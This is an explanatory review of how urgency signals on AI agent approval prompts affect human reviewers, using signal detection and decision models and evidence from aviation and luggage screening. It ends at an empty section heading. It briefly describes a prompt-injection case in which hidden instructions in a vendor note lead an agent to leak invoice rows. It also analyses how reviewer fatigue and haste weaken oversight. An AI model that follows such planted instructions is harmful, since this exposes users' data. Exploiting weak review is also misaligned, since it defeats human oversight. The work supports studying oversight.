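# Urgency Signals from AI Systems and the Quality of Human Approval

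## What an urgency signal is and how the quality of an approval is measured

AI agents are programs, built around a language model, that can send email, edit files and run commands on a person's behalf. Many stop before a consequential step and show an approval request, which a person, the reviewer, allows or refuses. Some approval requests carry an urgency signal, which is anything that marks the request as pressing, such as a countdown, a severity label, a risk score, a colour, a sound or words in capitals. Much of the evidence on whether people then decide better, worse or only faster comes from aviation, medicine and computer security, where machines were interrupting people long before language models existed.

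Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent with the job of reconciling supplier invoices. The user wants the outside auditor to receive summary totals only. Midway, a vendor's note with hidden instructions leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The reviewer then sees something like this:

> Send report.csv to the auditor? Allow / Refuse

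Now suppose a designer dresses up the same request:

> **URGENT** (in red) | Risk score: 82 of 100 | 0:30 remaining
> Send report.csv to the auditor? Allow / Refuse

The file, its recipient and the forbidden rows in it are the same, and the reviewer has learned nothing about the attachment. The reviewer now also has to work out whether 82 measures the risk of sending the file or the risk of keeping the auditor waiting, and what happens at zero.

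### Four things that pass for urgency

The thirty-second limit may be real. Time pressure, in the strict sense, is an actual limit on the time to decide. It comes with an expiry default, which is what the system does if the reviewer has not answered when the time runs out. The system can proceed, refuse or keep waiting. If it keeps waiting, the countdown was not a real limit. Real limits seem to be uncommon so far. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs agents, four of the five systems tested wait indefinitely. Defaults can also arise by accident. The same guide describes a program that answers its own open request with "cancel" when it shuts down. The agent later reads this as a refusal, although nobody refused.

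A message that time is short differs from a time limit and may have its own effects. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) separated the two in timed negotiations. Some negotiators received a numeric countdown, while others received a reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching, without a number. The reminder carried less information but led to more closed deals. The negotiators were language models, so the result is not evidence about human reviewers, but the design would work just as well with people.

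How serious a matter is has little to do with how soon it needs an answer, and emergency managers have long rated the two separately. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), a standard format for public warnings, has separate compulsory fields for urgency, severity and certainty. Urgency is the time available to respond, with values such as "Immediate" and "Expected" (within the next hour). Severity is the size of the threat to life or property, from "Minor" to "Extreme". Certainty is the confidence that the event is happening or will happen, with "Likely" meaning a probability above roughly 50%. The recommended action and the message's expiry time have their own fields. By these definitions, the leak of invoice rows might be severe and quite certain but not urgent, since the auditor can wait until tomorrow. A single risk score of 82 combines all three, so it could mean a minor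 problem that is likely or a disaster that is unlikely.

Another urgency signal is escalation, in which the system repeats an unanswered request more prominently, first with a banner, then a sound, then a red window. The repeats contain no new facts unless the situation has changed. Three reminders and one answer count as one decision, so a researcher who logs each dismissed reminder as a refusal will make the reviewer look far more cautious than they were.

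### Which way a signal pushes

An urgency signal can make a reviewer more likely to approve or more likely to refuse, depending on what it is about. If a command that deletes the only backup is labeled "critical", the label warns about the action itself, which is a reason to refuse. The same label on a request to clear old logs before the disk fills up in four minutes warns about the consequences of delay, so it is a reason to approve. A reviewer who sees only the label has to guess which is meant. If half the reviewers in an experiment guess one way and half the other, the average may show no effect even though the label influenced nearly all of them.

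An urgency signal can influence a reviewer without causing a mistake. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out the standard result that the best threshold for a decision depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome. A person who works with a warning system should therefore use two thresholds, and be readier to see a problem when the system has raised an alert than when it has not. By the same logic, a reviewer may be right to approve more during a genuine outage.

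Urgency signals help a reviewer only if they are calibrated, meaning that the stated risk or urgency matches how often it proves right. A reviewer gains nothing from heeding a risk score if requests scored 82 turn out to be harmful no more often than requests scored 12, or from hurrying to meet a deadline that the agent made up.

### Why the approval rate is not enough

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. The approval rate alone doesn't measure the quality of those approvals, because it depends on the mix of requests as much as on the person answering them. If 97 of every 100 prompts should be approved, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would someone who refuses three of every 100 at random.

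Anthropic therefore ran a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one prompt had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, so the harmful approval rate, the share of harmful requests that the reviewer approves, was about 86%. This is much more informative than the 97%, but measuring the quality of approvals also requires knowing how often the same testers approved the sound prompts, and Anthropic does not give that figure.

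The second measure is the legitimate approval rate, the share of sound requests that the reviewer approves. Hossain and colleagues report it alongside the harmful approval rate because an interface can reduce harmful approvals simply by getting people to reject everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Five language models judged recommendations, some with a planted error, while the study varied how detailed an account of its own checking came with each one. The models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, so they were nearly flawless when measured by harmful approvals alone. Yet the most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when no account came with them, and 96% when the account was most detailed. The harmful approval rate alone would miss wrongful rejections by human reviewers in the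 same way.

Approval rates can also be compared fairly only when the requests are similar. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions that appeared in ordinary prompts, and 66.8% of those that appeared when their own policy decided which actions needed a prompt. Because the policy had already filtered the actions, the difference can't be attributed to a change in how people judged them.

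Reducing the reviewer's choice to two buttons is also a simplification. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists products in which the reviewer can attach comments or modifications to an approval. An experimenter has to decide whether "yes, but change the recipient" counts as approving the request. They also have to decide whether to count a request that expired unanswered and went ahead by default, since it had the effect of an approval but no one judged it.

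### Sensitivity and criterion

Even with both rates, it can be hard to tell what has changed. A reviewer who approves more harmful requests may have become worse at spotting them, or may spot them as well as before but be more reluctant to refuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the early 1950s, distinguishes between these explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

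Each request can be treated as arousing some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who refuses any request that arouses more than a cut-off level. Harmful requests arouse more suspicion on average, but the groups overlap because some sound requests look odd and some harmful ones, like report.csv, look fine. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for harmful requests and the average for sound ones, in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell harmful requests from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A higher c means that the reviewer needs more suspicion to refuse a request, and so is more inclined to approve.

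Refusing a harmful request counts as a hit. Refusing a sound one counts as a false refusal. (Textbooks call that error a false alarm, a term better kept for a warning when nothing is wrong.) The formulas, as in Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, are:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false refusals)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false refusals)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about −1.64.

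In a hypothetical example, a reviewer answers 80 sound and 20 harmful requests without time pressure, then a similar set under a countdown.

| | At leisure | Under a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Sound requests approved, of 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Harmful requests approved, of 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Approval rate | 82% | 90% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 95% | 97.5% |
| Harmful approval rate | 30% | 60% |
| Hits | 70% | 40% |
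| False refusals | 5% | 2.5% |
| d′ | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| c | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Harmful approvals have doubled. The reviewer leans more towards approval and has also become worse at telling harmful requests from sound ones. A manager with only the approval rate would see a modest rise from 82% to 90%, and might be pleased that work was moving faster.

Of the six additional harmful requests that got through, the shift in leaning explains about two and the loss of sensitivity about four. If only the leaning had changed, by just enough to bring false refusals down from 4 to 2, d′ would have stayed at 2.17 and z(hits) would have been 2.17 − 1.96 = 0.21. The reviewer would then have refused 58% of the harmful requests, or about 12 of the 20, but actually refused 8.

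The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in how readily the inspectors call an item faulty, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had instead become less able to detect faults. Likewise, a reviewer who has grown too willing to approve may need a reminder of the harm a bad approval can do, while one who can no longer tell good requests from bad ones needs more time or better information.

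Sensitivity also depends on both the reviewer and what the screen shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The reviewer can find out what that code does only by opening the script, and a short countdown leaves no time for that. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists insufficient presentation time among the things that stop overseers from noticing relevant cues.

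Both measures can change at once, as they did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. There, 20 people with a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 harmful requests and 110 of 120 sound ones. Another 20, whose screen showed the user's original restriction and the combined consequence of the agent's steps, approved 29 of the harmful requests and 103 of the sound ones. These totals give a d′ of about 1.3 with the conventional prompt and 1.8 with the fuller screen, while c drops from about 0.75 to 0.2. The better-informed group was therefore better at telling harmful requests from sound ones, and also warier. The figures are rough because they pool each group's answers, which is reliable only when the people in the group are similar in ability and leaning.

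A display can also shift people's leaning (their criterion) without changing their sensitivity much. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who received a recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme than those without AI help, but neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. Knowledge of the task improved people's sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion. An evaluation that measured only accuracy would have missed the shift in criterion. The study did not test urgency signals, but a red label could plausibly have the same effect.

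Benk and Miller count finding a theme as a hit, so a low c in their work means readiness to accept, whereas a low c in approval decisions means readiness to refuse. Some authors also leave out the minus sign in the formula for c. Anyone comparing studies has to check which answer counted as "yes".

The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for harmful and sound requests, and researchers cannot test that assumption from yes-or-no answers alone. The formulas also give no finite result when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, as when a reviewer never refuses a sound request. A common correction is to add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. With only 20 harmful requests in each condition, the standard error of the invented reviewer's change in d′ is about 0.56, larger than the drop of 0.46. Researchers would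 need many more decisions in a real experiment before they could attribute such a drop to the countdown.

### Automation bias, overreliance and habituation

Automation bias and overreliance are common terms in this literature for what goes wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking it oneself. Overreliance is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes as leading people to miss erroneous or unfair outputs. Any approval of a harmful request fits that description, but the reviewer is not always at fault. For example, the person who approved the report.csv request may have checked everything on the screen.

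Habituation is a weakened response to a signal caused by repetition. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a closely related problem, approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Designers can easily mistake this fatigue for consent, and an agent that learns from repeated approvals to stop asking may be drawing the wrong conclusion. Habituation can appear in the measurements as a higher c, if the reviewer still reads each request but has come to expect nothing wrong, or as a d′ close to zero, if the reviewer has stopped reading.

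## What formal models predict about deadlines, false alarms and tired reviewers

A countdown could lower a reviewer's d′, raise c, or do both. Formal models derive such changes from stated assumptions about how people decide. They show what pattern of errors to expect if a countdown works in a particular way, but not what it does to real reviewers. Psychologists have a well-developed model of decisions under time pressure, and elementary probability is enough to analyze warnings about rare harms. A 2026 simulation, the only one of the three that is about AI agents, models reviewers who tire.

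### Deciding by accumulating evidence

In the drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between two answers keeps a running total of the evidence and answers when the total reaches a boundary. Let +a be the boundary for approving a request and −a the boundary for refusing it, with the total starting at zero. Over a short time dt, the total D changes by

dD = v dt + σ dW

The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence builds. It is positive for a sound request and, in the simplest case, negative but equal in size for a harmful one. The second term is random noise of strength σ, which makes the total fluctuate and sometimes reach the wrong boundary first.

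Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006), give the standard results for how often the person is right and how long the decision takes on average:

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−2va/σ²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/σ²)

With v and σ both set to 1, in arbitrary units of time, a boundary of 1 gives 88% accuracy and a mean decision time of 0.76. Halving the boundary to 0.5 cuts the mean time to 0.23 and accuracy to 73%. Doubling it to 2 raises accuracy to 98% but increases the mean time to 1.93. Extra time therefore adds less accuracy as the boundary rises. Halving the boundary from 1 to 0.5 also lowers the reviewer's d′ from 2.4 to 1.2 while c stays at zero, so haste alone makes the reviewer worse at telling the requests apart without adding a bias toward approval or rejection.

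If a hard cut-off forces the reviewer to answer at time T, the answer depends on whether the total evidence is above or below zero at that moment. Sensitivity, d′, is then 2v√T/σ, so cutting the time to a quarter halves it. A cut-off is also less efficient than letting reviewers choose when to stop. A reviewer who must answer at exactly 0.76 is right 81% of the time, compared with 88% for one who averages 0.76 but can stop early when the evidence is clear and continue when it isn't.

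More time helps only if there is evidence to collect. With a drift of zero, accuracy is 50% wherever the boundary is, and Bogacz and colleagues note that the best strategy is then to guess immediately. The earlier "python3 setup.py" prompt comes close to this case, unless the reviewer uses the time to open the script.

Deciding faster can also increase the number of correct decisions a reviewer makes in a given time. Suppose one unit of time passes between each answer and the next request. The reviewer with a boundary of 1 makes 0.50 correct decisions per unit of time, and the hastier one with a boundary of 0.5 makes 0.59. Bogacz and colleagues show that there is always a single boundary that maximises this rate, and that setting it slightly too high lowers the rate less than setting it slightly too low. A deadline could therefore help a reviewer who deliberates too long. But this rate treats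 a wrong decision as no worse than a missed correct one. If each wrong decision instead cancels out one correct decision, the slower reviewer does better, with a net score of 0.43 per unit of time against 0.38, and a harmful approval may well outweigh more than one correct decision.

### Boundaries that fall as a deadline nears

A fixed boundary is risky when a deadline is coming, because the total may not reach it before time runs out. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, derived the best policy for someone who loses a little for each moment of delay, 1 for a wrong answer and d for missing the deadline. They proved that the two boundaries should move towards each other and eventually meet. A person who insists on near certainty at the start should accept much less later on and, at the last moment, give whichever answer looks even slightly more likely.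 The result also holds for a wide range of cases where the person doesn't know exactly when the deadline will fall.

The proof requires d, the penalty for missing the deadline, to be at least half the penalty for an error, which is the average penalty for a blind guess. If d is smaller, an undecided person may do better to let the time run out, and the boundaries may widen as the deadline approaches.

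This condition matters for approval requests because what happens when a request expires determines how much is lost if the reviewer doesn't answer. If the request simply comes back an hour later, little is lost and the reviewer has no need to guess. If the agent loses a day's work, the loss is large. Automatic refusal fits the model less well, because Frazier and Yu's penalty d is the same whichever answer was right, while automatically refusing a harmful request loses nothing. A reviewer who leans towards refusing can let the request expire, and only one who leans towards approving has to act on incomplete evidence. If expired requests go ahead instead, the reviewer who leans towards refusing has to act before finishing the check.

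Neuroscientists also use the term "urgency signal", but for a process inside the brain. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* describes recordings by Hanks and colleagues from neurons that track the evidence for each answer. Part of the activity rose over time for both answers, regardless of the evidence, and rose more steeply under pressure to be fast. This rise brings both answers closer to the boundary, so it has the same effect as a falling boundary. A countdown on a screen may or may not trigger this process.

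*Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* compared several models of how people make decisions under more or less emphasis on speed. In the best model, the urgency signal changed with the emphasis on speed, while the average drift stayed the same. According to this model, people in a hurry take in evidence as well as they otherwise would but act on less of it.

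Researchers disagree about whether human decision boundaries normally fall over time. *Time-varying decision boundaries* reports that Hawkins and colleagues pooled eight studies and found more support for fixed boundaries, and that Voskuilen and colleagues found the same in five of six experiments. Deadlines seem to make a difference, though. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* cites evidence that people answer with less confidence as a deadline approaches, and that falling boundaries describe timed judgements of moving dots well.

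Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that model decisions in road traffic, where the evidence changes and the chance to act runs out. In one study of drivers turning left across oncoming traffic, only a model with a falling boundary reproduced the pattern of response times, but in a study of overtaking, a falling boundary did not improve the fit. Bontje and colleagues also warn that a good fit doesn't prove the boundary falls, since a growing sensitivity to the evidence can produce similar behaviour.

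One way to check for falling boundaries is to compare the accuracy of quick and slow answers. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) proves that early decisions are more accurate than late ones if the boundary falls, and less accurate if it rises. A log of approval times might therefore reveal whether reviewers lower their standards while a request is open. The requests would have to be equally difficult, because reviewers take longer and make more mistakes on hard ones even when the boundary is fixed.

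### Scores and defaults that give one answer a head start

The running total need not start at zero. A low risk score, a preselected "Allow" button or a long run of sound requests could all move the starting point towards approval, so that approving takes less evidence than refusing. With a starting point z, the chance of approving is

P(approve) = [1 − exp(−2v(a + z)/σ²)] / [1 − exp(−4va/σ²)]

where v is negative for a harmful request. The table sets drift and noise to 1 in size, and in the last two rows the reviewer starts halfway to approval.

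| Boundary | Starting point | Sound requests approved | Harmful requests approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88% | 12% | 2.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 73% | 27% | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 97% | 36% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 90% | 54% | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Lowering the boundary reduces d′, while a head start mostly raises c. Together they let through more than half of the harmful requests, compared with about a third or fewer for either alone.

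A person's initial leaning matters more as time gets shorter. *Hitting probabilities for fast stochastic search* (2024) shows that almost all decisions made before a very tight deadline go the way the person was leaning at the outset, even if the leaning is slight and the evidence points the other way. This is because the running total of evidence rarely has time to reach any boundary but the nearest. The result concerns people who do not know about the deadline, so it doesn't depend on their deciding to hurry.

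A head start can be justified, because a good decider should begin closer to the answer that is right more often. Bogacz and colleagues give the best starting point as σ²/2v times the logarithm of the prior odds. If 97% of requests are sound, the odds are about 32 to 1 and the starting point is 1.74. That is past a boundary of 1, so the reviewer should approve without reading. Bogacz and colleagues confirm that, once the odds are lopsided enough, someone who wants the most correct answers per unit of time should always pick the likelier answer immediately.

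This advice assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If the time to answer is fixed and a harmful approval were 32 times as bad as a needless refusal, that difference would exactly cancel the odds and put the starting point back at zero. Automatic approval can therefore be sensible for harmless file edits but reckless for payments, even if the same share of requests is sound.

A risk score might instead affect the drift, by changing how the reviewer reads everything else on the screen. Bontje and colleagues describe a model of pedestrians facing a car that gives way, in which a signal on the outside of the car added a fixed amount to the evidence for crossing. If a score only shifts the starting point, its effect on c shrinks as the reviewer gets more time, because the other evidence comes to outweigh it, whereas the effect grows with time if the score biases the drift. An experimenter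 could distinguish the two by showing the same scores with short and long time limits.

### Why most warnings about rare harms are false

The share of harmful requests also determines what a warning is worth. Suppose a detector flags 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, which corresponds to a d′ of 3.3. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, it flags 95 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of warnings that turn out to be right, is 95 out of 590, or 16%. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests are harmful, the same detector flags nine or ten of them and about 500 harmless ones, so only 2% of its warnings are right. In general,

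positive predictive value = hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, h the share of harmful requests that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that even a sensitive collision-warning device with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn of crashes that were not going to happen, because crashes are so rare, and that drivers dislike false warnings. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) add that operators who receive such warnings often respond slowly or not at all.

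Designers have limited options for making warnings more accurate. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, only 2% of warnings would be correct even if the detector caught every harmful request instead of 95%. Reducing false alarms has a larger effect. If the designer made the same detector stricter, so that it flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests, about 37% of warnings would be correct. But at an unchanged d′ of 3.3, it would then miss 42% of the harmful requests.

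A warning that is wrong 98% of the time can still be worth heeding. If it raises the estimated chance of harm from 0.1% to 1.9%, refusing outright makes sense when a harmful approval would do more than about 53 times as much damage as a needless refusal. Checking before answering may be worthwhile even when the potential damage is much smaller.

The starting-point formula shows how a good warning can leave behaviour unchanged. Assume equal costs, the same drift and noise as before, and a boundary of 1. With 1 harmful request in 100, the best starting point is 2.3 without a warning and 0.8 with one. The warning brings it inside the boundary, so the reviewer reads the request. With 1 in 1,000, an equally informative warning moves the starting point from 3.5 to 2.0, which is still outside the boundary, so the reviewer approves without reading, with or without the warning. An observer might attribute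 this to alarm fatigue, although the calculation includes no fatigue.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the tiredness itself. A program called a guard gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets actions below some threshold run and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

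r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

If the reviewer's capacity, C, is 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. The chance of a catch then falls to 80% at the 35th review, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding actions, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or blocking. A dangerous action could get through because the guard let it run or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it. Escalating more actions to the reviewer reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second.

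| Capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case the reviewer catches more when the guard escalates less often. This is a simulation, however, and Turan states that the shape of the result follows from the assumed fatigue. If the simulated reviewer never tired, nothing dangerous would get through when the guard escalated everything. No one has fitted the fatigue formula to real reviewers.

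The result also holds only if the guard can partly tell dangerous actions from safe ones. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five, but no one catches an action that the guard lets run. If the guard picked actions at random, each additional review would raise the expected number of catches, and escalating everything would be best. Asking less often helps only because the guard mostly leaves out harmless actions, which saves the reviewer's attention for the others. Even at the best rate, 64%, the reviewer sees 80 actions, more than three times a capacity of 25.

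Turan's model has no urgency signals, but it implies a use for them. Suppose the guard escalates all 125 actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, and accurate severity labels put the 83 dangerous ones at the front of the queue. By Turan's formula, about 37% of the dangerous actions would get through, compared with 42% at the best escalation rate. If badly calibrated labels put the dangerous actions last, about 74% would get through. Labels could therefore greatly change how many dangerous actions get through without changing how the reviewer judges any single request.

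Several simplifications limit what the percentages mean. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, so two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, while in ordinary use nearly all may be safe. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, so Turan regards the figures for dangerous actions as lower bounds. Fatigue depends only on the number of reviews, so 60 requests in an hour are as tiring as 60 in a week, and rest doesn't help. The model also leaves out how often the reviewer refuses safe actions, so it can't be used to tell whether a tired reviewer has become worse at telling dangerous actions from safe ones or just readier to approve. Measurements of alarm fatigue in hospitals come from real people, though hospital alarms differ from approval requests.

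### Telling the explanations apart

All three models predict more harmful approvals under conditions such as a shorter time limit, a larger share of sound requests or a longer queue, even when the harmful requests themselves are unchanged. These predictions do not depend on the reviewer being careless. Under the same models, urgency signals could also help. A severity label could prompt the reviewer to raise the boundary and read more closely, a calibrated score could improve the starting point, and an accurate ranking could put dangerous requests first, before the reviewer tires. A countdown that carries no information about the request can do none of these things directly, though it might speed up a reviewer who spends longer than the decision warrants.

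An experimenter would tell the explanations apart by changing one condition at a time. If only the time limit gets shorter, the accumulation model predicts a lower d′, and also a change in c if the reviewer initially favors approval or rejection. Neither the base-rate calculation nor Turan's formula predicts any change. If only the share of harmful requests falls, c should rise while d′ stays roughly the same, provided that the reviewer knows or learns the new share. If the time limit and the share of harmful requests both stay constant and harmful approvals still increase over a session, that suggests limited capacity.

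Response times also help distinguish a lower decision boundary from a starting point closer to approval. A lower boundary speeds up both approvals and refusals, whereas a starting point closer to approval speeds up approvals and slows refusals.

Giving reviewers a break should make it possible to tell fatigue from learned distrust. A tired reviewer should do better afterward, though Turan's formula has no term for recovery. A reviewer who has learned that 98% of the warnings are false has no reason to take them more seriously after resting, and would need a detector with fewer false alarms to do so.

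## Experiments that give people less time to judge a machine's advice

Aviation offers the closest laboratory counterpart to an approval request. Under "management by consent", automation proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator agrees. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance was unsound or because the automation carried it out wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped.

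### Missing what the machine does beyond the request

A goal conflict lies in the clearance itself, such as an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines an implementation conflict as one that arises when the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or does the task in an unwanted way. The pilots in the 2001 experiment were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

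*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reports that when a pilot enters a new landing runway, flight computers on some real aircraft delete the altitude limits stored for the old one. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but if the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the crew to respect those limits. Pilots do not expect the deletion, so they do not look for it. An AI agent could cause the same problem with a command that updates ten software packages in addition to the one the user asked about. A reviewer who checks only for the requested update will find it and approve the command.

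Olson attributes such misses to how pilots monitor automation. They look at the few instruments that should confirm what they expect to happen, instead of scanning them all. He also cites a review of decisions under time pressure, which found that hurried people use less information, give more weight to the sources they consider most important and stick to one strategy. A hurried pilot is therefore likely to confirm the expected change and then stop checking.

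Convenience can have a similar effect. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the state of their own aircraft and were less likely to notice a "descent" that would take them upwards. When the aircraft began to climb, some lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot. Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation were both associated with poor detection, so distrusting a machine evidently does not make someone good at checking it.

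More misses under time pressure could mean a lower d′, or a higher c if hurried pilots also refused fewer sound clearances. Olson and Sarter's explanation points towards a lower d′. They blame poor feedback from the automation and pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do, both of which leave pilots with less evidence. Olson reports that most pilots in a survey had been surprised by their automation despite their training. Reviewers of AI agents may well be worse off, since few have comparable training in what an agent's commands do.

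A second experiment closely resembles a choice between "Allow" and "Refuse". In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to assign unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. With less time, people detected fewer of the automation's errors, according to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025).

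### When following the machine helps

Depending on a machine is a mistake only if the machine is worse than the person's own judgement. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, tested this with a simulated drone task in which people searched for targets with an automated aid. They varied the time available and the aid's reliability. People under time pressure depended more on the aid, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when the aid was unreliable.

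*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) reports that Rice and Keller found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did as well as the aid alone or better. The 2013 study itself varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less with easy targets, since people who can find a target unaided gain little by deferring to the aid.

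A simple calculation shows how the same haste can help or harm. Suppose a person follows the aid without checking on a share w of decisions and uses their own judgement on the rest. If the aid is right with probability r and the person with probability h,

accuracy = wr + (1 − w)h

Suppose also that a shorter limit raises w from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers h from 80% to 70%. These numbers are invented.

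| Aid's accuracy | Joint accuracy with ample time | Joint accuracy in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | 90% |
| 85% | 82.5% | 82% |
| 60% | 70% | 62% |

With these numbers, haste helps if the aid is right more than about 87% of the time.

An agent's proposal is also advice to approve the action. If 97% of requests are sound, that advice is right 97% of the time, and by the same formula, hurrying raises a reviewer's overall accuracy from 88.5% to 91.6%. But the advice is always wrong when the request is harmful, so hurrying also raises the approval rate for harmful requests from 60% to 86%, while the refusal rate for sound requests falls from 10% to 6%. This would look like an improvement in an experiment that measured only accuracy. Even if the benefit Rice and colleagues found is real for target detection, it may be a poor reason to hurry people who approve payments.

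### Searches that end too soon

Luggage screeners, like people approving an AI system's actions, have to decide when to stop looking. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds per X-ray image, with a countdown on the screen. After a brief glimpse of the whole image, participants could see only a small part at a time, through a window they moved with the mouse. This let the researchers measure how much of each bag a person inspected.

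People with 5 seconds were worse at detecting guns and knives, and they uncovered less of the image when the bag contained no threat. A standard model of visual search predicts this pattern. People can stop as soon as they find a knife, but otherwise they have to keep looking until they have covered the bag or given up, so a time limit mainly cuts short the searches that find nothing. Approving a request is like declaring a bag clean. By this reasoning, a countdown shortens the check most when the person ends up approving the request.

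For half of the images, participants also had an automated aid. It showed a red or green circle before the image, then a frame of the same colour around the image. The aid was 85% accurate. In each block of 60 images, 30 of which contained a threat, it gave eight false alarms and missed one threat, so about 78% of its warnings were right. Participants did worse with the aid than without it. The researchers attribute this to the aid's moderate reliability, since an aid can't be expected to help someone who already does about as well alone.

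Some of the additional misses at 5 seconds may also have occurred because people ran out of time before answering. When that happened, the program recorded "no threat", which amounts to letting the bag through.

Two of the three researchers also ran a pair of luggage-inspection experiments that Salatino and colleagues cite as a warning about haste. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds per image and worked without an aid, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before the person inspected the bag, and having less time reduced everyone's performance, with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after the person's inspection but before the final decision, and having less time reduced performance only among people working without an aid.

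Advice therefore protected against the time limit only when people saw it after looking for themselves. A likely reason is that people who already know the machine's answer search less, while those who look first can combine two partly independent judgements. Even so, neither experiment found any overall gain from time pressure, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

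### AI advice before and after an answer

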